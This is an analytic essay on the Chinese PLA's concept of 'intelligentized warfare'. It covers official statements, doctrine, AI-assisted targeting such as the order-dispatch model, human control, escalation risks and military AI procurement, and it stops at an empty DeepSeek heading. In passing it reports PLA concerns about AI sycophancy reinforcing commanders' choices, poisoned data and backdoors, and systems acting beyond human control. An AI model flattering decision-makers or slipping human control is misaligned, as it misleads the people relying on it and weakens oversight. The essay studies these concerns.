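# The People's Liberation Army and "Intelligentized Warfare"

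## What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's name for a form of war in which artificial intelligence (AI) is used throughout sensing, command, weapons and logistics. Chinese planners also apply the root word, 智能化 or "intelligentization", to factories, hospitals and city services. Three writers at China's National Defense University gave one of the shorter military definitions in 2018. Iida translates it as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods" in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

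The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and includes every service, from the army and navy to the newer space and cyber forces. The Party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands it. According to *People’s Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, Xi told the 19th Party Congress in 2017 that the PLA should complete its modernization by 2035 and become a "world-class" military by 2050. The leadership later added a goal for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding. The official aim for 2035 is now to have "basically" modernized, which leaves room for judgement about whether the PLA has met it.

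### Three stages, one missile battery

PLA writers describe intelligentized warfare as the last of three stages. Mechanization gives a force large numbers of modern weapons and vehicles. Informatization connects them through networks, sensors and data. Intelligentization adds AI to process the data, support decisions and automate systems.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a mechanized battery of anti-ship missiles is stationed on a coast. It has good missiles on good trucks, but its crew can fire only at what their own radar shows. Because the earth curves, that may be only a few dozen kilometres of sea, however far the missiles can fly. Orders come by voice radio.

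Now suppose the PLA informatizes the battery. A drone, a patrol aircraft and a satellite send it the positions of ships far beyond the horizon, and headquarters sees the same picture. The crew can use the missile's full range, but their screen shows four hundred moving dots. Most are fishing boats and freighters, some are duplicates from different sensors, and a few are decoys. Someone has to work out which dot is a destroyer before it moves away.

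In the intelligentized version, software merges the duplicates, estimates which ship is which, sends the drone back for another look where the estimate is uncertain, and proposes which battery should fire and when. An officer approves the proposal. In more ambitious writing, the officer sets rules beforehand and the system acts within them.

The third stage depends on the second, since the software has nothing to work on until the sensors and networks exist. 王 (2024), of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, described in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑* (on the "inner logic" of developing the three together) how each era produces the technology that overcomes its own limits, with the mechanized age producing the computer and the information age producing AI.

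PLA writers disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a new kind of war, and Iida sorts them into camps. Li Minghai of the National Defense University treats it as a new mode, as distinct from informatized war as tank warfare was from fighting with spears. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call it "the highest form of informatized warfare". Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position. In this view, there is continuity because AI is a kind of information technology, but AI could change war as much as nuclear weapons did if it develops far enough. The disagreement matters in practice because if intelligentized war is only the most advanced informatized war, the PLA's existing guidance already covers it, and the leadership does not need to issue new guidance.

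### The official wording, 2017 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, put AI on the national agenda in July 2017 with its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of the plan concerns the economy and public services, though it also calls for civilian and military users to share technology. Its line on the armed forces is an aspiration: "Through AI, elevate national defense strength and assure and protect national security."

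In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described war as evolving towards its informatized form and added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon", a sentence analysts have quoted ever since. In the previous defence white paper, in 2015, it had written only of informatization as the coming form of war. It did use the word "intelligent" for weapons, and Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* quotes its description of new ones as "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned".

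In August 2020 the National Defense University released a new edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, which China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* describes as "a core textbook for senior PLA officers". Compared with the 2017 edition, the 2020 edition has new material on "intelligentization", wartime political work, logistics and major war operations.

In his report to the 20th Party Congress in 2022, Xi called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". The English wording is from the translation of Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang's article was part of a series in *People's Navy*, a newspaper for Chinese sailors, meant to help them understand what the phrase implied. Xi also told the PLA to study the features of informatized and intelligentized war,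 keeping both terms.

The Chinese government (2025) then issued a white paper on national security as a whole. Its key phrase describes national security as "the cornerstone of steady and sustained progress in Chinese modernization". The government said it aimed to explain its thinking and share its experience with other countries, so the paper is less authoritative on how the PLA should fight than a text addressed to the force.

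The Politburo, the Party's leading body, held a study session on military modernization on 30 July 2026, which produced the top leadership's most recent statement. Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office gave the lecture. Xi then called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and further work on the PLA's network information system. The aim, in Xinhua's English wording, was to "gradually establish an intelligent military system" (*Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization*, 2026).

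The Chinese phrase, 逐步构建智能化军事体系, means "gradually build an intelligent military system". According to 新华社's *强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), the official Chinese account of the session, Xi set out tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. He wanted the PLA to meet its 2027 goal on schedule but, consistent with "gradually", attached no date to the intelligent military system. He also put the Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces ahead of technology, and demanded tighter supervision of major projects as part of the campaign against corruption.

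### Is it doctrine?

Foreign writers often call this body of ideas doctrine. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes the 2020 textbook as "a decisive doctrinal turn" that made intelligentized war the dominant paradigm of future conflict. In ordinary military usage, doctrine means the authoritative principles by which a force trains and fights. Whether these texts count as doctrine depends on who issued each one and who must follow it.

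Burke and colleagues describe a hierarchy of Chinese military guidance. The Party's military theory is at the top, and each supreme leader extends it. Next are the strategic guidelines, in which the Central Military Commission sets out what kind of war the PLA should prepare for. Operational concepts and combat manuals follow from those guidelines, which rarely change. In 1993 the Commission directed the PLA to prepare for "local wars", meaning limited wars rather than a world war, under high-tech conditions. It changed the conditions to "informatized" in 2004 and the wording to winning "informatized local wars" in 2015.

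The PLA's manuals best fit the term "doctrine," but they are largely secret. The PLA issued a fourth generation of them in 1999, developed a fifth without formally issuing it, and was working on another when the RAND team wrote. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission put a trial outline for joint operations into force but did not publish the text.

Most of the texts that mention intelligentized war are not doctrine. Party Congress reports and Xi's speeches bind the PLA politically, and officers have to study them and act on them, but the passages on AI cover what force to build, not how to fight with it. White papers explain policy to the public and to foreigners. *Science of Military Strategy* is teaching material. *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research centre on the PLA, warns that the book "is not a bible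 of Chinese strategic thinking" and that its influence on PLA leaders is "almost impossible to gauge". Mayer's argument still has some merit, since the officers who study the book may one day write the manuals. That makes the textbook a clue to future doctrine, but not evidence that a decisive turn has already happened.

Newspaper theory articles rank lower still. The *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, prints many of them, and officers use them to argue for ideas under their own names. Publication shows that a theme is acceptable and probably welcome, but it does not make the argument an order. One such article, *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (李, 2026), proposes using AI to help turn military theory into practice, which suggests that theory does not already govern what units do.

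As far as the public record shows, no official text has replaced informatized war as the form of war the PLA prepares for. As late as December 2024, two researchers at Taiwan's defence ministry think tank wrote that the PLA might change its guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones (翟 and 謝, 2024, *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*).

Newer evidence comes from the PLA's official glossary, the 《军语》, which defines military terms for the whole force. It is binding, but only on the words officers use. A new edition, the first since 2011, was issued to units in late 2026. In the *PLA Daily* article *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向*, 康 and 贾 (2026) reported that the compilers had revised more than 80 per cent of the content. New entries include "saturation attack by unmanned swarms" and "bionic robot technology". Yet an expert from the Academy of Military Science who helped compile the glossary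 said its purpose was to serve joint operations "under future informatized conditions" (未来信息化条件下).

One expert's phrase in a newspaper is weak evidence, and the expert may have used it out of habit. But it appeared four months after Xi called for an intelligent military system, in an article announcing the PLA's new standard vocabulary. Intelligentization is best described as an official goal for building the force, with a large theoretical literature. The published guidance is still to prepare for informatized war, though secret regulations may have gone further.

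### Why a war of systems needs AI

The demand for AI comes from an older theory of how to win. Chinese strategists hold that modern forces fight as systems of sensors, command posts, weapons and supply that depend on networks. According to Burke and colleagues, these strategists believe that confrontation between complex networks decides modern wars, rather than a contest of force against force or platform against platform. 李 repeated this premise in November 2026.

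System destruction warfare (体系破击战) follows from this idea. It aims to win by paralysing the networks, sensors and command posts that hold an enemy force together. Sinking every ship in a fleet is slow and costly, but a fleet that can no longer find targets or receive orders is much less useful even if it is still afloat. Chinese analysts drew this lesson from American campaigns, beginning with the Gulf War of 1991. In 2005 Hu Jintao, then China's leader, directed the PLA to master strikes on the key nodes of a stronger opponent's networks.

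In a 2018 RAND study that Burke and colleagues draw on, Jeffrey Engstrom found four kinds of target in PLA writing. One is the flow of information, such as the data links between a radar aircraft and a ship. Another is the essential functions of command, reconnaissance and firepower. PLA authors also want to break up the structure that joins these parts, and to disrupt the timing of the enemy's operations so that each step comes too late for the next.

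Multi-domain precision warfare (多域精确战) is a more recent operational concept that offers a method for finding and striking the targets that matter under the theory of system destruction. The best-known account comes from the US Department of Defense, which told Congress in 2022 that the PLA had begun discussing it in 2021 as a "core operational concept". Under this concept, a shared network uses big data and AI to help find weak points in an opponent's system, and joint forces then strike them precisely with whatever combination of land, sea, air, space, cyber and electronic means suits the target. Much of the public detail comes from American officials, so it deserves some caution.

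Both ideas make choosing targets difficult. Suppose an enemy force has 200 radars, relays, command posts and launchers, and the PLA can strike five at the outset. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose the five. Experienced planners would quickly dismiss most of them, but the value of each target depends on the others (a relay matters little if a second one carries the same traffic), and the enemy will move, switch off or reroute equipment as soon as the attack begins. A ranking of targets may therefore be out of date within hours. Multi-domain warfare adds more options, because planners must also compare a missile with a jammer or a cyberattack for each target. Software that could track these changes and re-rank the options in minutes would be very useful to a force that plans to fight this way.

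The theory also creates a defensive need, because a PLA that depends on networks gives its opponent the same kind of target. It has to detect damage and reroute faster than the opponent can inflict it. Burke and colleagues concluded that the future of China's ambitions for innovative strategy and doctrine depends largely on whether the PLA can apply big data and AI militarily and combine the results with its existing ideas about joint operations.

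### The idea in November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the *PLA Daily* carried *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (on 中国军网), a theory article by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng on how a military's "operational system" becomes intelligentized. They cite the rapid progress of AI and the fear of falling behind other powers as causes of the change, then turn to the problem the missile battery ran into. They argue that informatization has connected the force and delivered masses of data in real time, but people working by hand cannot process it all, and this bottleneck holds back the whole system. They propose embedding AI in the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a simple model of a military decision cycle.

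Sheng and colleagues' larger claim is that AI changes what counts as military strength. They expect an intelligentized force to keep improving during a war as it uses new combat data to update its algorithms, so the side whose system adapts faster would pull further ahead the longer the war lasts. In the traditional picture, each side's abilities are roughly fixed when the war begins, and the balance between them is largely settled by then. Sheng and colleagues offer no case or experiment to support their forecast.

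They divide the change into three phases. In the first, a military adds AI to separate tasks without changing its organisation. This brings local gains and teaches people how far to trust the machines. Once these tools become indispensable, the old structure limits their use, so the military has to rebuild its chain of command and the make-up of its units around them. In the last phase, the system senses, decides, coordinates and adapts largely by itself. They insist that this phase needs more human rule-setting and supervision, and warn of opaque algorithms, poisoned data and failures that spread from one node to the rest.

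Sheng and colleagues do not place the PLA on this scale. Thirteen days later, the same newspaper printed a commentary that came closer to doing so. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, 张 (2026) wrote that preparing for intelligentized war is compulsory and should be done before a rival does it, but that some units with the new equipment still plan and command by old habit, using intelligent platforms "with the thinking of mechanized war". 张 called even an advanced smart weapon a technological ornament if it lacks connected data and trained people.

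## How AI is meant to work in command and targeting

Much PLA writing about AI concerns the step in the missile-battery example where software proposes who should fire and an officer has to respond. Two extensive surveys of this writing draw on different kinds of text and differ on how much the PLA worries about the dangers.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in military news media and 16 academic journals where PLA-affiliated researchers publish. Most of the journal papers describe engineering work, such as methods for tracking ships or planning a drone's route. The team started with some journals and added others as it went, so it may have missed relevant work. Many journals put only abstracts online, and the team had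 no good way to tell which papers mattered to the PLA.

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read every article on military theory that the *PLA Daily* printed in 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI. Decision-making was the most common use, with 40 articles, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons and 10 on battlefield awareness. Another 14 covered cognitive domain operations, which try to shape what an opponent's public, soldiers and leaders perceive and decide. These essays reflect what PLA theorists hope AI will do, while the engineering papers describe problems that researchers are still trying to solve.

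### From finding a target to choosing a response

A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers had divided much of it into smaller technical problems.

When several objects fly towards the coast, the defenders first have to find them, which may mean picking a small drone out of a cluttered image or noticing radar jamming. Software then classifies them, and PLA papers on this step cover recognising flight patterns and the type of group in a formation. To track the objects, the system has to keep identifying which is which as they turn, cross paths or drop out of view. Work on the targeting step deals with guiding a weapon and planning its path.

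Four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University worked on predicting the intent of unmanned aircraft. Such an aircraft might be scouting, preparing to attack or acting as a decoy, and a defender who cannot tell which may waste scarce missiles. Decision support draws on all the earlier steps. Papers on decision support cover plans for firing, deploying forces and conducting missions that combine several domains, and a few aim to automate the decisions.

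Each step passes its estimate to the next, so small errors add up. If five steps were each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, the chain would be right about 77 per cent of the time. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because decoy makers try to fool the detector, the classifier and the intent model at once.

PLA researchers are also trying to combine data from land, sea, air, space and cyber forces, and to get drones in a swarm to divide tasks among themselves. All of this depends on communications. Zhou Xiaoli of the National University of Defense Technology calls the battlefield information network the foundation of the kill chain. Wang and colleagues infer that the PLA has not solved the problems of limited bandwidth, delays and interference, because other researchers are still working on them.

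### The order-dispatch model

In 2025, Gao and Chen, two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, the part of the PLA that faces Taiwan, described how the parts might work together. They called their proposal an "order-dispatch" model, after the terms 订单 (order) and 派单 (dispatch), which Chinese readers know from delivery and ride-hailing apps. Commanders would issue a list of targets that changes in real time, without deciding in advance which weapon will strike each one. Software would then find a weapon for each target, as a ride-hailing company's software picks a driver for each passenger.

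In the passage Wang and colleagues translate, the software needs the current target list, the capabilities of the available weapons and an estimate of the damage each would do. It compares the options, assigns the strikes and connects the units that will carry them out.

Suppose the target list contains a ship, a radar and a communications relay, and the force has a missile battery, an aircraft and a jammer. Only the battery can reach the ship. If the radar comes first on the list and the battery is assigned to it, nothing is left to attack the ship. Software that assigns weapons to all the targets together would reserve the battery for the ship, send the aircraft against the relay and use the jammer on the radar.

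A longer list would have far too many pairings to compare by hand, but mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to solve the simple form of this problem without trying every one. The difficult part is estimating where the ship is, whether it really is a warship, how likely the missile is to get through and how much losing the ship would hurt the enemy. If those estimates are poor, the software can choose bad pairings even when its calculations are correct.

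The software Gao and Chen describe assigns strikes and closes the kill chain "autonomously" (自主), with no step at which an officer approves. They nonetheless call it a decision-support system, a term that normally means the software proposes and a commander decides. An officer could still intervene by controlling what goes on the target list, ruling out certain weapons or areas beforehand, approving each assignment, or cancelling a strike under way.

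Approving each strike individually gives the officer the most control, but it is the slowest method. If the software proposes 40 strikes at once and the officer spends 30 seconds on each, the last approval comes after 20 minutes, when some of the targets will have moved. The officer will feel pressure to approve strikes in batches, and the force will be tempted to rely on rules set in advance.

In their *PLA Daily* article of November 2026, Sheng and colleagues want commanders to concentrate on rules of engagement and limits of authority, and to let a large number of "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) act within them. People would go from approving each step ("in the loop") to supervising and intervening ("on the loop"), and might eventually be "out of the loop". As a safeguard, Sheng and colleagues propose human checkpoints, with the system handing a case to a person whenever its confidence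 is low. This would help with blurred images and conflicting reports, but less with a good decoy, which the system would misidentify with high confidence.

### Why deciding is harder than seeing

Wang and colleagues doubt that AI can speed up every part of this process equally. They think existing AI is well suited to the observe and orient stages of the OODA loop, which include finding and identifying possible targets. These tasks are fairly narrow, and engineers can check a system's output against pictures people already labelled.

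Deciding what to do about a target is a different problem, because the system has to predict the result of each choice, including how the enemy would respond and whether the strike would serve the mission. Wang and colleagues said AI needs a robust "world model" for this, a term they used to cover physics, cause and effect, and ethical and social judgements about risk. They believed that existing systems lacked one and that automating the decision steps would probably take "a step change in the quality of AI". They made an exception for targets clear enough to need little judgement.

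They were describing the models of late 2025, and AI has since become much better, including at long tasks that require planning. Sheng and colleagues now write that algorithms recognise images, plan routes and generate plans at close to or above human level. Dmytro Sizov reports in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), published on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, that the US military used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran.

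RAND's doubts about planning are therefore less persuasive than they were, but the doubts about judgement in war are harder to settle. Nobody has data from a war between China and the United States, or can tell beforehand whether a plan for one is right. A better general model may reason more carefully about such a war, but the PLA would still have trouble finding out whether the model's answers were good.

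### The "five incapables"

Like most armed forces, the PLA wants to make decisions faster, and it has also long worried about whether its officers can make them well. Its phrase the "five incapables" (五个不会) refers to officers who cannot judge a situation independently, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. Few serving officers have had the chance to learn these skills in combat, because the PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam.

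The software described in the research papers matches the list quite well. A combined picture of the battlefield could help an officer judge the situation, planning tools could suggest decisions and deployments, and fast replanning could help with surprises. Wang and colleagues think advanced AI could be an attractive way to make up for officers' weaknesses, but they present this as something to watch for and do not say the PLA has adopted it.

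Some of the theorists Takagi read were more ambitious and expected AI to enter decision-making in three phases. First, officers would ask a language model trained on past wars about similar cases. Later, the model would turn a commander's guidance into plans for reconnaissance, firing and whole operations. In the last phase, AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. One argument for this was that AI had beaten 90 per cent of candidates on the US bar exam, so it might well surpass most commanders. That argument is weak, even though models have improved since 2023, because the bar exam has known answers and no opponent trying to mislead the candidate about the facts.

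The main objection is that officers who cannot judge a situation independently will also struggle to judge the software's assessment of it. PLA writers make a similar point. One from the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argued that AI cannot take responsibility for what happens, so its users must know its limits and ask it the right questions. Other PLA researchers propose standard courses, a library of teaching cases and temporary postings to large civilian construction projects, where officers could practise working with AI.

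In June 2026 the *PLA Daily* warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with people even when those people are plainly wrong. The newspaper was concerned that such models would support choices commanders had already made and ignore the alternatives (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). An officer with poor judgement might then become more confident without making better decisions.

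How far software could compensate for inexperience probably depends on the task. It can help an inexperienced officer calculate fuel, schedule movements or see which units are free, and mistakes in these tasks tend to show up quickly. It helps much less when the officer must judge whether the picture on the screen is false. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Takagi reports a trial comparing PLA officers with and without such tools, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

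There may also be a political motive. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi's purges of senior officers and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI both stem from Xi's doubt about the force's competence. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Of the six men Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only one was left, a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. The purges have made experienced commanders scarcer at the top, but Lim is inferring that Xi sees AI as a remedy, and the PLA would have good military reasons to want the technology even without the purges.

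### What PLA writers worry about

PLA researchers often complain about data. Wang and colleagues found that they lack real examples of complex air combat and of underwater conditions, where sensors also work poorly. The researchers want to collect more data from varied operational settings, standardize measurements across systems and design algorithms that can learn from small samples. They also propose using synthetic, or computer-generated, data. This would give them more examples, but a real enemy may not behave as the simulation's programmers expect.

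More sensors would not solve the problem. The theorists in Takagi's survey pointed out that intercepted messages and reconnaissance images arrive without labels, and that an enemy's camouflage mixes false data with real data. Some doubted that the methods behind speech recognition and self-driving cars would work as well in war.

Deception could also become more elaborate. Wang and colleagues cite PLA writers who expect enemies to feed AI systems fake signals, maps and videos, and who think AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" without clearing it. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (on uncertainty in intelligentized command), published in the *PLA Daily* in November 2026, argues that AI has made the battlefield more transparent but has also hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain of command. A commander who sees three contradictory reports knows that something is wrong, but may never learn that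 they disagreed if software merges them into one symbol on a map.

PLA writers use the term "information cocoon" (信息茧房) for a related danger, in which officers see only the information and explanations that an algorithm selects. They also worry about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that a model can produce. AI can also make mistakes that no human would, and staff may overlook these because they are hard to imagine. Other writers worry about hidden backdoors in the software, or attacks on the computing centres and power plants that keep it running.

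### Escalation and human control

Wang and colleagues found much less in PLA publications about escalation, AI acting outside human control, political instability and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They could not establish why. PLA researchers may not take these risks seriously, may discuss them only in restricted journals, or may regard them as a subject for civilian experts.

The theorists Takagi cites warned in 2023 about unmanned weapons going out of control, unintended first strikes, and operations that move too fast for political leaders to contain a crisis. In May 2020, a contributor to the PLA Daily had already described great powers caught in a prisoner's dilemma, each adopting unreliable AI for fear of falling behind. The same writer imagined a system that could quickly identify targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plan strikes on them. An opponent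 with so little time to react would have more reason to attack first. Sheng and colleagues listed similar dangers in 2026.

The studies differ partly because of their sources, since an engineer writing about ship tracking has little reason to discuss nuclear stability. RAND's result more likely reflects a gap in recent research than a failure by the PLA ever to consider the problem. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* describes a separate Chinese debate about AI in nuclear command that covers both benefits and risks. The gap still matters, because a designer cannot work out what to build from general warnings. Some of the warnings are also aimed abroad. One group of PLA academics wrote that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene in other regions.

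The order-dispatch model could cause escalation even if nothing malfunctioned. An enemy radar might both guide conventional missiles and warn of nuclear attack. Software that scored the radar only on the first role could rank it high on the target list and order a strike within seconds. The other side might see the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack. To prevent such a strike, someone would have to know about the radar's warning role and write a rule about it before the fighting began.

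In November 2024 Xi and the US president, Joe Biden, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify this. Their statement does not rule out AI in the warning systems that would inform such a decision, and it does not cover conventional strikes, the subject of most of the PLA work described here.

Chinese officials speak about human control more broadly when they criticise the United States. In March 2026 a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, about reports that Washington had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI. In a reply published under the title *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (on keeping military AI under human direction), Jiang said that giving algorithms power over life and death erodes the ethical limits of war and responsibility for it. His statement publicly commits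 China to the principle of human control but does not specify what a PLA officer must approve.

On 1 October 2026, the *PLA Daily* argued in *军规先于算法* ("military rules come before algorithms") that a technical advantage does not automatically become fighting power. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through the organisation, tactics and command that armies built around them. On this reasoning, a force needs good rules to benefit from its algorithms, whether or not it is worried about losing control of them. On 3 December the newspaper put more weight on responsibility. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms) credited algorithms with speed and pattern recognition, but reserved value judgements and ultimate responsibility for people.

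Such assurances have become more common. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases that give the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. Articles with such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the assurances grew somewhat faster than coverage of AI. Because the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, the count is good evidence of the position the institution wants to take, but it cannot show how units configure their software.

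Senior officers also still ask for more automation. Sizov reported in August 2026 that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. This could be consistent with the official line if "final authority" means authority over the rules. Sheng and colleagues describe the human of the future as a designer of rules and a final arbiter. An officer could set the limits, watch the software assign strikes and keep the power to stop it, without deciding on any individual strike.

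## How civilian AI reaches the PLA

Commercial companies build China's most capable AI models, and civilian universities do much of the research behind them. The PLA has its own laboratories, but it needs outside suppliers for much of the software its theorists write about. The policy meant to bring in those suppliers is military-civil fusion (军民融合), which joins China's civilian and defence economies so that each can draw on the other.

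In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced an earlier policy, "civil-military integration" (军民结合). It encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, so a munitions factory might also sell motorcycles. Deng wanted to help the civilian economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao announced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. Under Xi, the government also wants civilian technology to strengthen the PLA, and civilian companies to compete with defence groups that have had little reason to improve.

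Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public and prefer "integrated national strategic system". *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) could not establish why, but found no change in the goals for the defence sector. One possible reason is that American officials had begun citing military-civil fusion to justify sanctions.

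### From request to award

A PLA unit that wants software to translate foreign radio messages, for example, publishes a request for proposal that describes what the software must do and may require Chinese-made hardware. Companies, universities and research institutes submit bids. The unit then publishes an award notice with the winner's name, usually the price, and the names of up to three bidders. If the unit wants a particular supplier, it can skip the competition and publish a sole-source notice.

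*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA procurement requests, which show what units want. Award notices show which supplier a unit chose, but neither requests nor awards show that the software was delivered or worked. Public records often end at the award because a supplier that does well may get its next contracts by private invitation.

That prospect helps explain why thousands of organisations bid for fairly small jobs. Military work can also bring higher profit margins than the crowded civilian market, and registered suppliers get subsidies and prestige.

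Private companies still face considerable obstacles. State-owned groups receive preferential treatment, and historically only they could compete for most major weapons contracts. Secret projects also require a clearance. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is a rare exception. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, in one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete military system.

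### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In these notices, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one award. The prices given in 2,090 of the notices totalled $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

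Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 count as "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Another 55 are universities or research institutes, which leaves about 40 state-owned groups.

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other categories. But the prices in their notices totaled $100.8 million, compared with $242.9 million for the state-owned groups and $43.4 million for the research institutions. The average state-owned contract was worth $747,340, over four times the nontraditional average of $170,048. Research institutes that belong to state-owned groups won $132.9 million, more than all the repeat-winning nontraditional vendors combined, from 121 contracts.

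The state-owned groups seem to keep more of the large projects, while private firms supply many of the parts. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. One of its institutes in Nanjing received $5.1 million to build a system for collecting and using large amounts of data. iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company and the most successful nontraditional vendor, won 20 contracts, including one for translation and another for decision support. Many of the smaller firms sell drones, simulators or analysis software.

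This contrast covers only the repeat winners. Subtracting their contracts from the total leaves about $148 million for roughly 1,200 organisations that each won once and that CSET did not classify. If all of them were nontraditional vendors, that category would have received about $249 million, slightly more than the state-owned groups. That assumption is extreme, since some were surely universities or state-owned companies, but the funding gap across the whole dataset could be much smaller than in the published figures.

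Civilian universities also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates false targets to test drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian database of military links had rated low-risk, won five. One was for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

### How good the counts are

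CSET's dataset leaves out secret contracts, so it probably misses much of the most sensitive work. Its definition of "AI-related" is also broad and includes hardware that "may" incorporate AI. CSET searched project titles for words such as "software", "data" and "server", separately asked a language model to judge each notice, and had a person settle disagreements between the two. This should have removed many irrelevant purchases, but a contract in the dataset may still involve little AI.

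The ownership categories rely on what companies say about themselves. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a company under US export restrictions, until 2021, when the parent sold its shares to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. Tengden's founder had been a deputy director at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in the company. Both companies count as nontraditional suppliers, which means they are outside the old state-owned groups but not necessarily independent of the state.

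Prices are missing for just over a fifth of the contracts won by state-owned groups and by nontraditional vendors. Because the shares are similar, the missing prices probably do not explain the difference between the two totals, unless one side's unpriced contracts were unusually large. The total for research institutions is less reliable because 36 per cent of their prices are missing.

McFaul and colleagues also report that nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned groups. They take this as a challenge to the belief that state-owned groups face little competition. The evidence is weak, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. A firm that won two contracts and came fourth in eighteen others would appear to have a win rate of 100 per cent. The calculation also covers only organisations that had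 won at least two contracts, which pushes the rates up.

The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 per cent, though the report gives 16 per cent. The stated value rose by 12.5 per cent. Buying probably increased, but two partial years are too short to establish a trend, and the PLA may also have changed how much it published.

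### What changed after 2020

Private suppliers were prominent before these notices appeared. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 per cent were on US export-control or sanctions lists. AI accounted for about 1.9 per cent of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020. The study estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, most of it outside the publicly available contracts.

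The newer dataset is about eight times larger, but it covers a longer period and more kinds of goods and services, so the difference between the two totals does not measure growth. The later study shows more clearly who gets the money, and it finds civilian universities doing applied military work. It does not show that private companies entered the market only recently.

Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) gives a smaller number, 1,617 procurement notices since 2020. Datenna searched for two Chinese words, 智能 ("intelligent" or "smart") and 智慧 ("smart" or "wise"), so its count includes security systems for "smart" buildings but would miss a drone contract that used neither word, whereas CSET tried to remove smart classrooms and libraries. Datenna also sells database access to clients who screen Chinese companies, which gives it a commercial interest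 in finding hidden risks. Its examples are useful, but its total does not measure the same thing as CSET's.

### DeepSeek as a military product

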